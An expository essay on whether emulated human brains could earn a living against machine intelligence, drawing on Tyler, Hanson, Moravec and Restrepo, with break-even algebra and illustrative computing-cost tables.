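# Whether emulated humans could compete economically with machine intelligence

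## The claim that uploads will not matter economically

An emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human, but economists, philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about what would happen if somebody did, including whether emulations could earn a living in an economy that also contains artificial intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which emulations do most of the work. In 2008, Tim Tyler, who wrote about machine intelligence on his website and in blog comments, instead expected uploads to be "economically irrelevant".

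The usual proposal for making an emulation starts with a dead, preserved brain. Technicians would cut it into very thin slices and scan them finely enough to recover a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The map does not show how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, so the modellers would have to supply that from neuroscience before they could run the emulation. They would then have to give it a body, robotic or simulated. Some biologists think this is hopeless. PZ Myers, who has worked on zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long, quotes the slice-and-scan recipe in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), a post on Freethought Blogs, and says of the idea that it might produce an accurate simulation, "It won't. It can't." If Myers is right, uploads will never matter to the economy because they cannot be made, whether or not they could have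 competed. Tyler did not rely on this argument, and said explicitly that he was not calling uploads impossible.

Machine intelligence is AI that people engineer or train without copying any individual's brain. Its makers choose its design, goal and training material. The makers of an emulation would instead copy a person's brain, along with that person's education, memories and temperament. They might not need to understand how the brain produces its skills, much as a programmer can move an old program to new hardware without knowing why it works. They would also copy the person's other traits, such as ambition, personal dislikes and a tendency to get bored. An unaltered emulation is one whose abilities, motives and character nobody has edited, though it may still run faster than a biological brain, exist in many copies and learn new things.

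### The 2008 exchange

Tyler made his claim in the discussion of *Ethical Injunctions*, a blog post published on 20 October 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on making superhuman AI safe. The post was about rules that people should keep even when breaking them seems right. One of its examples was a half-finished AI that shuts itself down if it ever decides that it ought to deceive its programmers. In the comments, a reader called MichaelG asked what a safe AI, or "Friendly AI" in Yudkowsky's vocabulary, would actually do. Yudkowsky replied that it would work out what people would ask of it if they knew what it knew and thought as fast as it did. MichaelG thought this was the wrong order, since someone would have to build and trust a superintelligence to learn what a trustworthy one should do.

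MichaelG proposed uploads instead, as "the best version of Friendly AI we are going to come up with". He argued that people know a good deal about human minds, including how they fail, and have long practice at spotting lies and madness. Engineers could compare an upload with its original to check that the simulation was working. They could start with selected individuals, move on to whole uploaded communities, and run them faster only as trust grew. In time the uploads would come to dominate research and government because they thought faster. MichaelG partly accepted the standard objection that uploads are so complex that designed AI will arrive first, and he allowed that uploading might even require a very competent AI. But he guessed that hardware able to support uploads would arrive only a few years after hardware able to support a powerful designed AI. That might be too little time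 to design and test the AI, in which case simulating brain tissue could be quicker.

Tyler first argued that once AI exists, hardly anyone will be interested in emulating a brain, and that the field would resemble the building of mechanical flying birds, a pastime for a few hobbyists. MichaelG replied that neural simulation projects were already under way and that plenty of "nerds" would consider becoming uploads. Tyler answered that the technology for uploading lies "some considerable distance" beyond the technology for an engineered intelligence, and that much of the reason to develop it disappears in between. He thought humans would probably enslave their machines at first, so an upload would have few rights. For safety, its keepers would have to confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it would need "extreme personality surgery" before it could contribute usefully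 to society. All this would preserve continuity of consciousness, which Tyler said "isn't worth much in the first place". He concluded that uploads will not compete with machine intelligence "without major mind surgery". He suspected that the idea attracts people mainly because they hope it will let humans keep up with machines, which he called wishful thinking.

There is little doubt about who wrote what. The collection *All of MichaelG's Comments + Replies* includes both the proposal and a later challenge that he addresses to "Tim", and Tyler signed a longer essay, *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, in which he makes the same points about timing, legal status and safety. Tyler did not soften his view. Posting as timtyler, he wrote that the idea that uploads might come first "just seems silly to me."

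MichaelG reasonably asked whether anyone had any idea what uploads or a general AI would require and, if not, how Tyler could compare them. He thought the immense amount of data from scanning a frozen brain was a solvable problem, and that running the model was a matter of computing power. He admitted there was "a huge distance" between a simulated scan and a working virtual human, but asked whether it was really greater than the distance to "building a FriendlyAI from first principles". MichaelG was comparing uploads with an AI that is provably safe, while Tyler was comparing them with an AI that can do the work. Both could be right, since uploads could arrive after the AI that can do the work but before the one that is provably safe. Tyler's comparison is the relevant one for the economic question, because an employer can put a machine to work without proof that it is safe.

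Tyler answered that uploads need far more computing than an engineered mind does. He cited the figures in *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil, and said that Kurzweil's estimate for uploading was much too low, though his argument did not depend on the exact numbers. He inferred that because uploads need several orders of magnitude more hardware, their software is probably several orders of magnitude more difficult too. That inference is weak because the appeal of copying a brain is that it may avoid some of the design work, so uploading could well require more computing but less ingenuity.

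The point about hardware is stronger, and it supports a broader conclusion than Tyler drew from it. Suppose an emulation needs a thousand times as much computing as a machine that does the same work, and the price of computing halves every two years. The emulation then becomes affordable about twenty years after the machine, since ten halvings cut the price by a factor of roughly a thousand. But in that twentieth year the emulation still costs a thousand times as much to run as the machine, unless someone has found a more efficient way to run it. MichaelG's gap of a few years implies a far smaller factor, since on the same assumption about prices, four years corresponds to a factor of four. Their disagreement about dates was therefore partly a disagreement about running costs, though neither of them put it that way.

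Tyler's last remark was that uploading would require high investment for a low return, and that "There are easier ways to produce simulated humans." He presumably meant machines that behave like people without being copies of anyone. Such machines might satisfy an employer who wants human-like work, but they would not satisfy a person who hopes to survive death or keep a place in the labour market.

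### Four claims in one

Tyler's summary runs together several propositions, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Uploads will arrive after machine intelligence.
2. Few people will want to become uploads.
3. An unaltered emulation will be unable to earn its keep.
4. Altering an emulation enough to make it competitive would cost the personal continuity that was the reason for uploading.

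Personal continuity is whatever makes a later mind count as the same person as an earlier one. The proposition about continuity is partly a reconstruction. Tyler said that uploads would need surgery and that continuity was the reason for going to all the trouble, but he did not explicitly say that the surgery would destroy continuity. Without that link, his remarks about surgery are only a complaint about expense.

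Let a subjective hour be the amount of computation in which an emulation experiences one hour of thought, and let *c* be its cost. Let *p* be the price at which a machine would do the work the emulation does in that time. An employer who is free to choose between them will not pay the emulation more than *p*, so the emulation can cover its running costs only if *p* ≥ *c*, the break-even condition. Where machines cannot do the job, or where the customer insists on a human mind, the emulation can charge up to whatever the work is worth to the buyer. An emulation needs to cover its costs in only one line of work to support itself, although a single narrow line might contribute little to the world economy.

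Late arrival matters, then, if machines can already do everything an emulation could do for less than *c*, because there would be no market for emulations. If machines are still expensive, or bad at some kinds of work, emulations can take that work. Even an emulation that came first would keep its job only until a machine undercut it. Tyler suggested that late arrival could also make uploads irrelevant because investors would lose interest and nobody would finish the technology. But investors who care about returns would lose interest because they expect machines to be a good enough substitute, so this also depends on price. Patients, scientists and rich people afraid of dying might pay for the technology for other reasons. And if MichaelG was right that finishing it may take a very competent AI, machine intelligence would bring uploads nearer.

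Low demand for uploading is even less reliable support for the conclusion, because an emulation is software. If its operators can copy it, one willing and able volunteer could fill a million posts, so it matters little whether a thousand people or a hundred million wanted to be uploaded. A shortage of volunteers would limit the workforce only under further conditions, for example if the law forbade copying, the few volunteers lacked the skills employers want, or the copies refused to work. Tyler's remarks also concern different groups of people. His comparison of the field to mechanical birds was about the people who would build emulations, while his points about slavery and sandboxes in effect described the prospects of the people who would become them. Those prospects are grim for a volunteer, but a worker without rights may look cheap to an employer, so the same legal facts that deter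 volunteers could make it easier for an emulation to break even. Sandboxing would make it harder, because it restricts the jobs an emulation can do.

Tyler did not say which traits the surgery would have to change, and the term is broad. Here, a major personality alteration means a direct change to an emulation's motives, character or basic ways of thinking, not running it faster, copying it or training it. MichaelG's plan did not involve any such change at the start. He wanted to begin with ordinary human minds, neither accelerated nor able to modify themselves, and gradually introduce faster or modified ones. The surgery also may not be available in time. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson suggests that people with a limited understanding of the brain would not modify it much, and that uploads would keep roughly the same motivations and cognitive abilities whatever was added on the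 outside. If engineers copy brains before they understand them, the first emulations will have to compete more or less as they are.

Under *Ethical Injunctions*, MichaelG gave an example of what could go wrong with more ambitious changes. In it, an AI upgrades two copies of the same person, giving one artistic talent and the other mathematical talent. Each copy then chooses its next improvement. The artist asks for verbal skills and the mathematician for musical ones, and after many rounds they are two completely different minds with different values. It is hard to say that both are still the person who was scanned. In another discussion, MichaelG noted that many people already take drugs that change their minds, such as antidepressants, and wondered whether uploads would modify themselves freely or, in his words, "fear losing ourselves in the process".

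Even if such changes do destroy continuity, uploads could still matter economically. The loss would deter people who upload in order to go on existing, but it need not deter an employer, or a volunteer who shares Tyler's low opinion of continuity. One such volunteer might be enough, since emulations can be copied. Heavily edited emulations could then do a large part of the world's work even if none of the people they came from had survived in any sense those people would have cared about. This would support Tyler's claim that uploading is no way for humans to keep up with machines, but not his claim that uploads will not matter economically. That claim also requires either that nobody makes the altered emulations or that they still cost more than machines that do the same work. The second is plausible if emulating a brain takes a lot of extra computing that editing its personality would not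 remove.

### What would count as irrelevance

Tyler gave no figure for economic irrelevance, but it can be taken to mean that emulations earn a negligible share of world income from work. His comparison with hobbyists suggests a share far below one percent. If emulations earned several percent, he would be wrong, even if machines earned nearly all the rest.

The total has to include what buyers pay for machines' work. Otherwise, if machines did almost everything, emulations could seem important by earning half of a tiny wage bill. It also makes sense to count what an emulation's work sells for, regardless of who receives the money. Under the slavery that Tyler expected, an emulation might earn nothing from work that made its owner rich, even though that work mattered economically.

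A person who owned land or shares before the scan, and still owned them as an emulation, could live well on the income even if machines could do any work more cheaply. Hanson makes a similar point about ordinary humans in *If Uploads Come First*. He notes that people today still go to work although they are very rich by ancient standards, but says that having loyal AIs of human ability would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave "hardly any point in working". An emulation in that position would be prosperous but, in the sense used here, irrelevant. Tyler dismissed the hope that uploading might save people from "economic obliteration", but ownership, like wages, is a defence against that. Ownership depends on the law, however, and an upload with as few rights as Tyler predicted might be unable to keep its property, or even the computer it runs on.

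## Arguments from how the human mind is built

An emulation that owns nothing must earn enough to pay for the computer it runs on, and how much that is depends on what a human mind needs in order to work. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought it needs a great deal. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), he imagined a distant future in which computers fill most of the inhabited universe. Programs that do mathematics, engineering, business or art have become at least as clever as people, and they live alongside human minds that have moved out of their brains. All of them must sell what they make to buy the memory and computing time they need to survive. Some build more computing capacity, some sell inventions, and others work as agents or banks. Any mind, human or artificial, that earns too little to cover its needs shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture, much as companies do now.

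### The cost of a simulated body

Moravec expected human minds to do badly in this market because they need a body. He pointed to sensory deprivation tanks, where people float in darkness and silence and, he wrote, begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. An emulation would therefore need constant sights, sounds and touch, either from a robot or from a simulated body in simulated surroundings. A chess program, by contrast, works from a compact mathematical description of the position and doesn't need a picture of the board.

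A human mind would also need programs and data translated into familiar things. Moravec suggested that other programs might appear to it as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounting entries as coins. The emulation would have to pay for the computing that simulates the coins and for the computing its own mind uses to turn the sight of them back into the idea of a sum of money, whereas an AI would read the number directly. Moravec compared a human mind among AIs to a diver in a heavy suit trudging along among dolphins.

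Moravec estimated that the equivalent of a human brain would fit in fewer than 10^15 bits. If the body and its immediate environment take a thousand times as much, the total is about 10^18 bits, 99.9 percent of it for the body and surroundings. He added that an equally intelligent AI could probably manage with less, because it needs no simulated body. But he introduced the factor of a thousand with an "if" and did not derive it. It also looks high for a working emulation. An emulated accountant could probably get by with a plain room, a screen and a pair of hands. Moravec reached 10^24 bits for a city of a million people by giving each of them a full 10^18, although neighbours could share the same streets. His figures also cover only storage. An emulation needs computing time too, and a simulated wall that nobody is looking at takes up memory without needing much computation.

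### From a cheaper body to a different mind

Moravec thought that uploaded people would have a strong financial reason to streamline themselves, and he described how they might do it in three stages. They would begin by dropping the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret raw sense data. Simpler programs would produce roughly the same experience of places, colours, smells and faces, but would represent only the details the person notices. Next, people would replace some of their innermost mental processes, a piece at a time, with programs bought from the AIs. In the end their thinking would keep no trace of a body.

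By Moravec's figures, nearly all the saving in memory comes at the first stage. If the body and surroundings take 99.9 percent of the total, removing them leaves an emulation that needs little more memory than the brain alone and keeps its motives and character. Moravec doesn't estimate how far this emulation would still lag behind AIs. He says only that AIs would handle data in ways suited to their tasks, which is compatible with a gap of a few percent or a factor of a million. His figures are therefore a reason to want an interface that uses less memory, but they give almost no indication of how much of what Tyler called mind surgery an emulation would need.

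Even the first stage may be harder than it sounds. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that, according to some theories, people reason logically by imagining a model of the situation, so abstract thought may also use the mental machinery for handling space. An engineer who removed that machinery to save memory might damage the emulation's ability to plan.

After the last stage, Moravec says, the mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". He does not object to gradual replacement itself. Earlier in the essay he describes people who replace failing brain tissue with electronic parts, bit by bit, and find their personality and thoughts "clearer than ever". Those parts do the same jobs as the tissue they replace, whereas the programs bought from AIs work differently. Since Moravec regards the human mind as organised around a body, he thinks a mind that has lost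 every trace of one has lost what made it human. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether it could still be the same person.

Tyler did not explain in 2008 why the surgery an upload needs would lead to the loss of what it hoped to preserve, and Moravec comes close to explaining it. His explanation holds only if the economic pressure never lets up, because an emulation can stop changing once it covers its costs. Moravec assumes that the AIs keep their advantage at every stage. He makes one exception, for a few humans who might make a living from human-flavoured art. Customers would be paying for their "baroque construction", so streamlining would spoil the product. Such artists could survive unaltered, but the few of them would earn a negligible share of the income in such a large economy.

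The economy that first employs emulations would be very different from the one Moravec describes. It would be full of people, documents written for people and tools shaped for human hands, so a human way of seeing things would be useful. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulation) is about this earlier period. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), calls the book too conservative to tackle later eras in which stranger beings may dominate. Moravec and Hanson could both be right, since they describe different periods.

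### Program and hardware in the brain

Tyler's essay *Against Whole Brain Emulation* deals with nearer engineering problems. It disputes Hanson's comparison between emulating a brain and moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer moves the old program by writing an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one. This is worth doing because the emulator is simple compared with the software it runs. Tyler argues that the reverse is true of a brain, because an emulator would have to reproduce the brain's small-scale parts. The large-scale structure grows out of these parts as they organise themselves and respond to the environment, so most of the complexity lies in the parts and the environment. He also argues that a brain does not divide neatly into a program and a machine that runs it, so nobody can extract the program alone.

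This would affect running costs as well as how hard an emulation is to build, because an emulator that cannot separate the thinking from the cells has to simulate the cells during every subjective hour. But one commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that a scan might capture most of the brain's design as an arrangement of very many parts of fairly few types, as in a circuit diagram. Modellers would then need to understand each type only once, and could use the same emulator for every later brain. If there are too many types to study, or if a neuron's behaviour depends on details that the scan misses, Tyler's objection stands. Another commenter noted that anyone who knows which details of the brain to leave out must already understand something of how the mind works, and can use that knowledge to design AI. Research that makes emulations cheaper could therefore also improve the AI they compete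 with.

Hanson agrees with Tyler that brains mix hardware and software, but the two draw opposite conclusions from it. Tyler's *Angelic Foundations*, a companion essay, calls the brain "an unmaintainable mess" and predicts that future minds will be modular, so that engineers can upgrade, repair and back them up. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why he thinks the mess has a hidden advantage. A programmer who needs a new function can write a self-contained module from scratch and connect it loosely to the rest. Memory is plentiful, so poor organisation hardly matters. Evolution was more constrained because brain tissue takes up space and energy. Each new ability required more tissue, the loss of an old ability, or a more compact way of representing what was already there. Hanson argues that over eons this pressure produced software that is hard to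 take apart but unusually well integrated, with abstractions that serve many purposes. Artificial code, by contrast, "rots", becoming more fragile with each adaptation until programmers give up and start again.

From this he infers that artificial code would take small, self-contained tasks that change quickly, while brains would take tasks that depend on many others, such as those near the top of an organisation. He also proposed a test: if he is right, code written by other code should be even more modular than code written by people, and should rot faster. A commenter confirmed that when a program generates code from the layout of a database, programmers regenerate the code whenever the layout changes and rarely edit it by hand. This is weak evidence, because people build such generators to rerun them and have little reason to make the output easy to edit.

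A bigger gap in the theory is that Hanson compares brains with code that somebody writes, and mentions only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces "a few parts" of artificial code. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting a fixed number of connections together, rather than by assembling separate modules. The network therefore has to fit everything it learns into limited space, as a brain does, and need not share the weaknesses of written software.

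Even a very well integrated mind would be difficult to improve. An unaltered emulation could start with all the strengths Hanson describes while engineers kept redesigning its competitors. Hanson replies that if emulations come first, the "descendants of brain code" may have become better organised by the time artificial code catches up. But those descendants would be edited minds, so his reply does not help unaltered emulations in the long run.

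### Birds, cities and robots with ambitions

Tyler's best-known comparison is with flight, which engineers achieved without scanning birds. He adds that water filters are not scanned kidneys and that the Hoover Dam is not a scan of a beaver's dam. In each case the engineers wanted only part of what the natural thing does. An aeroplane carries passengers, but it cannot perch, find food or raise young. The examples give good reason to expect machines to take over any job that somebody can specify separately from the human who does it, but they are less persuasive about jobs that consist largely of fitting in with other people.

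Hanson relied on that kind of fit in a bet with Joshua Fox about which sort of AI would first control more computing power than biological humans do. He staked the future value of $3,000 in shares on AI derived from emulations. He compared the mind to bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, which have adapted so closely to their surroundings that redesigning them from scratch rarely makes sense. The world economy has adapted to human minds in the same way, so he expected new minds that inherit all the detail of human minds to have a strong advantage. But a machine can also acquire much of that detail by learning from what people have written. Tyler concedes that an emulation arrives already trained, but answers that machines can train quickly when the data is on the internet.

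A commenter on Hanson's blog repeated that planes are not simulated birds, and another replied that people used carrier pigeons several millennia before planes, and horses before cars. The reply makes a fair point about timing, because people can harness something long before they can design a substitute. It is less encouraging for emulations in the long run, since machines eventually took over most of the work that pigeons and horses did.

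Tyler also doubted that there would be customers for emulations. He wrote that the organisations best placed to pay for intelligent machines, such as search companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency, want "something enormous with super-human abilities" rather than a human-sized mind. Copying an emulation could produce an enormous workforce, which is how large organisations get things done now. But the copies would have to talk to one another, and Hanson accepts that artificial code is better where a job needs fast, precise communication across anything larger than a brain. So Tyler is probably right about running a search engine, but his objection does not apply to an employer who needs one good manager.

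He also has doubts about emulations' motives, and says nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot whose ambition is to emigrate to Australia and become a TV star. Employers hire people who would rather be doing something else largely because no machine can do the job. If a machine did the same work at the same price, the emulation's ambition would be a disadvantage. A critic of Hanson's book, writing at Econlib (2016), expected buyers to avoid the problem by choosing "robot-like humans" to emulate, which would require no editing.

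### The variety of mental work

*Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, is Hanson's fullest answer to the idea that machines will take every job. *Our Future*, a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website, dates it to 9 July 2019 and *How Does Brain Code Differ?* to 21 January 2019. These dates fit the text, since the July post mentions a theoretical account from January and a commenter asks what had changed in the three years since his book *The Age of Em*.

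In the July post, Hanson asks why some technologies drive out their predecessors and others do not. Asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel ones, and air conditioning has largely replaced thick walls and fans in rich, hot places. Yet people still walk, build with wood and wear wool. He argues that an old technology survives if the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies between uses. Mental work is extremely varied, as are people and programs, so brains should remain the better choice for many tasks. At present, brains are handicapped in every task because they are stuck in biological hardware while computers keep improving. Emulation would remove this handicap, because emulated brains could run on the same machines as other software. Hanson even expects emulations to win back tasks that humans had recently lost to computers, since emulations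 would soon cost much less than human workers.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the average. Suppose that machines' cost advantage over emulations follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten. The share of tasks on which emulations are cheaper then falls quickly as the average advantage grows:

| Machines' average cost advantage | Tasks on which emulations are cheaper |
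|---|---|
| 10 times | about 16 percent |
| 100 times | about 2 percent |
| 1,000 times | about 0.1 percent |

Variety protects emulations in the first case but hardly at all in the last. Nobody has measured the average or the spread. Sharing hardware does not make the average small if emulations need far more computing than machines do, as Tyler argued in 2008. Hanson partly grants this, saying that a brain has to use all of itself to carry out even a simple sequence of calculations.

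Hanson's examples of surviving technologies also make emulations look a little more competitive than they would be. Walking survives partly because people already have legs, while an emulation would need computing power for every hour of work. Hanson says that gravel may do well measured by surface area and badly measured by traffic. Emulations could similarly keep many kinds of jobs and still earn very little.

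Hanson's own account of brain code raises a further difficulty. He says each kind of code has momentum, because it is easier to keep using the code that already does a task and to connect it to more code of the same kind. This favours human minds while humans hold most of the jobs. But if machines have taken over large groups of connected tasks before emulations arrive, it would favour the machines, and emulations would have to be substantially cheaper to win the tasks back.

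Hanson nevertheless became much more confident in his analysis. In *The Age of Em* he had expected it to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5 percent without that condition. In July 2019 he put the unconditional chance that it would be a useful guide at 80 percent, and offered to bet at even odds. The earlier 5 percent was a minimum, so his best estimate may have risen by less than the difference between the two figures. When a reader asked what had changed his mind, a reply, apparently from Hanson, referred to the theoretical arguments in the post, so the increase seems to reflect reasoning rather than new data.

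Hanson offered to bet that, within the first D doublings of the economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than X percent of world income pays for emulations' work. He did not fix D or X in the post, but said that his scenario would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income soon after they appeared. That would be more than enough to prove Tyler wrong. The count of doublings starts only when emulations become that cheap, so neither side can win if they never do.

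### The premise that general AI will not come quickly

All of this depends on what machines can do by the time emulations arrive. Hanson rejects the scenario in which one research team "invents" artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any mental task, through one or a few key insights. He admits that machines might then quickly displace emulations from most jobs, but he calls the scenario "pretty crazy" because innovation in computer science has so far come in modest steps. He also thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) had already identified slow progress towards general AI as one of the most important assumptions in Hanson's book.

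Both premises are empirical, and the July post argues only against a sudden leap. Steady progress could hurt emulations just as much. If machines' software becomes ten times as efficient every decade, without any single breakthrough, and emulations arrive thirty years after machines match brains, the average gap will be a thousandfold. In the example above, that leaves emulations with about 0.1 percent of tasks. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made the same objection without the numbers. The commenter wrote that Hanson's real competition was "regular progress in machine intelligence", and that emulations would probably arrive late and have "low economic significance".

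Hanson found a related expectation in two informal polls of his Twitter followers in August 2017. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, he reports that only a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software. The main reason people gave for expecting it to lose was that whole new kinds would appear. Hanson took this as a general belief in change rather than a specific argument, and pointed out that a new kind of software would start with less investment behind it. General-purpose language models have since cast serious doubt on his premises, but when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making the news, he still guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than AI of that kind to reach human level first.

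## Economic models of competition for work and computing power

If emulations reach human level before AI, as Hanson still guessed they might, their wages will depend mainly on how cheaply they can copy themselves. Hanson worked this out in *If Uploads Come First* with the example of an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her possessions or her job. She agrees if she expects the copy's wages, plus any money it starts with, to pay for a life worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings.

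The copy then faces the same choice. As long as contract law pays more than the lawyer's minimum, she and her copies have reason to make more, and each new lawyer pushes the wage down. A few willing people are enough to start this, provided they cannot agree to keep wages high. Hanson concluded that the wage would soon fall to nearly the lowest that any such lawyer would accept, and that copies of one person would make up a large part of the profession. In trades where no emulation had any training, copies would borrow money to learn the work, so wages would fall there too, but more slowly.

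Wages stop falling when too few capable emulations want more copies at the going wage, or when wages reach subsistence. Hanson defines subsistence as the point where a further cut in living standards would reduce an emulation's productivity so much that it could not afford even the lower standard. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes an earlier case, the Malthusian age, when people multiplied until they had used up the available land and their pay had fallen to what kept them alive. In Hanson's scenario, the supply of computers limits the number of emulations in the same way.

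Each emulation is poor in this scenario, but emulations as a group may earn a large share of world income because there are so many of them. Their wage stops falling at subsistence because nobody can supply the work for less. But if a cheaper artificial worker already exists, the price of contract-law work falls below the cost of running an emulated lawyer. She cannot accept a lower wage because she still has to pay for her computer. Her lenders lose their money, and nobody finances another copy. In his essay, Hanson expected the upload era to end once human-level AI arrived "at competitive hardware costs".

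### The break-even condition

An emulation can cover its costs only if a machine would charge at least as much for the same work. Computing makes up part of the cost on both sides, so it helps to separate it out. Let *p* now stand for the price of one computing operation, instead of the machine's whole price. Let *E* be the number of operations in one subjective hour of emulation, and *A* the number an AI needs to produce what the emulation produces in that hour. Let *K* be the emulation's other costs for the hour, beyond any that the AI has too. *K* might include legal supervision and repayments on the cost of the brain scan. If competition forces the AI's owner to sell at cost, the emulation survives only if

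*pA* ≥ *pE* + *K*

Dividing by *p* gives *A* ≥ *E* + *K*/*p*. Since *K* is at least zero, *A* must be at least as large as *E*. An emulation that needs more computing than the AI therefore loses money no matter how cheap computing becomes. If *K* is above zero, cheaper computing increases *K*/*p* and makes the condition harder to meet.

The AI's owner might charge more than it costs to run the AI, as software companies do to recover what they spent on development. If the owner charges three times the running cost, an emulation with no other expenses can match that price while using up to three times as much computing as the AI. But the owner can cut the price as soon as emulations start to take customers.

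### Comparative advantage on shared computers

Economists often answer fears of automation with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write a report with one unit of computing power, while a person takes all day. The person's brain doesn't use the AI owner's computers, so hiring the person frees that unit for other work, and the person can charge up to what the unit is worth.

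Now suppose the person is an emulation and needs 18 units of computing power to write the report. The owner would have to give up 18 AI reports to get one from the emulation. Because emulations and AI both run on computing power, the owner will choose whichever uses less of it for each task. A biological worker can make a living from the task at which the machine's lead is smallest, but an emulation needs at least one task that it can do with less computing power than the AI.

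Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, formalises the standard argument. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and each kind takes a specific amount of computing to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that this amount eventually becomes finite for all work and that the total supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is "supplementary", meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it.

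Restrepo proves that computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. People cannot keep some bottleneck tasks to themselves while AI does the rest, because the AI's output would keep growing while theirs stayed fixed. A person then earns the value of the computing needed to replace them. Wages therefore do not fall to zero, but labour's share of income tends to zero because computing grows and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a brain and a possible long-run total of 10^54 for all computers. Eight billion brains at the higher figure would be less than one part in 10^26 of that total.

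In Restrepo's model, an emulation's wage is *pA*, the left side of the break-even condition. A biological worker can spend that wage on food and rent, but an emulation must first pay *pE* for its computer.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Otherwise some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He notes that the proof fails if the workers need another scarce input that the AI economy also uses. For biological people that input might be land or energy, and Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply. Emulations need computers to exist, so even in a zone without AI they would have to match what AI's users were willing to pay for computers.

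Restrepo does not apply his model to emulated brains, but it has implications for them because running an emulation is itself a way to replace human work with computing. If it is the cheapest way, the price of the work falls to the cost of running an emulation, which is Hanson's subsistence wage. Hanson and Restrepo then describe the same kind of market, but with different machines setting the price of work. Restrepo's result about labour's share also depends on a fixed number of workers, whereas emulations can multiply as fast as computers. If emulations stayed cheapest for a constant part of the world's work, they could keep a constant share of income indefinitely, which biological workers in his model cannot do.

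Emulations may find it hard to stay cheapest, because some improvements in AI would not carry over to them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have. More efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. These figures cover training, so they do not directly measure *A*, the computation an AI uses at work. Emulations would also benefit from cheaper hardware, but not from better AI algorithms. They would need their own improvements, such as discoveries about which details of the brain a model can leave out.

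### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI generates a million tokens, or fragments of text, to do what a person does in an hour. If each token takes 2×10^11 operations, roughly what a network with a hundred billion active parameters needs, then *A* is 2×10^17. If a chip performing 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour and is always fully busy, the computation costs about 11 cents.

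| Emulation's operations per second | Operations per subjective hour | Ratio to the AI | Computing cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.6×10^16 | 0.18 | 2 cents |
| 10^15 | 3.6×10^18 | 18 | $2 |
| 10^18 | 3.6×10^21 | 18,000 | $2,000 |

At 10^15 operations per second, the emulation would cost far less than most workers in rich countries but 18 times as much as the AI. It would therefore get no work that the AI could also do, so comparing its cost only with human wages would overstate its share of the labour market.

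At 10^13, the emulation's computing costs about 9 cents an hour less than the AI's. If the emulation's other costs come to 5 cents an hour, it is still cheaper overall. But if computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the AI's cost falls to 1.1 cents an hour, while the emulation's total is still about 5.2 cents. The emulation then loses its job, even though it uses less than a fifth as much computing as the AI.

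Rest also adds to the cost of an emulation. An emulation that ran all week but worked only 40 hours would have to earn enough in each working hour to pay for 4.2 hours of computing, which would raise the lowest ratio from 0.18 to about 0.76. The operator could avoid most of this cost by starting a rested copy for each job.

The result is equally sensitive to how many tokens the AI needs to replace an hour of human work. If it needs a million, the emulation breaks even at about 5.6×10^13 operations per second, ignoring other costs. If it needs a hundred million, the threshold rises to 5.6×10^15, and an emulation needing 10^15 operations per second would win comfortably. An emulation needing 10^18 would win only if the AI needed more than 18 billion tokens.

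### How much computation a brain needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must reproduce, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, reviews several attempts to find out. In 1989 Ralph Merkle used the brain's energy supply and the energy that a nerve signal uses on each short stretch of fibre to estimate 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. AI Impacts collected published estimates and found a median of 10^18. In an earlier post, Sandberg used 10^22 to 10^25 "just to be on the safe side".

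Sandberg also calculates a physical limit on the brain's computation. Using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy for an operation that erases information, he finds that a 20-watt brain can perform at most 1.6×10^22 such operations per second. (The standard formula at body temperature gives about 7×10^21, a small difference when the estimates span so many powers of ten.) A digital emulation could need more operations than the brain's limit, because it has to calculate things that happen by themselves in living tissue.

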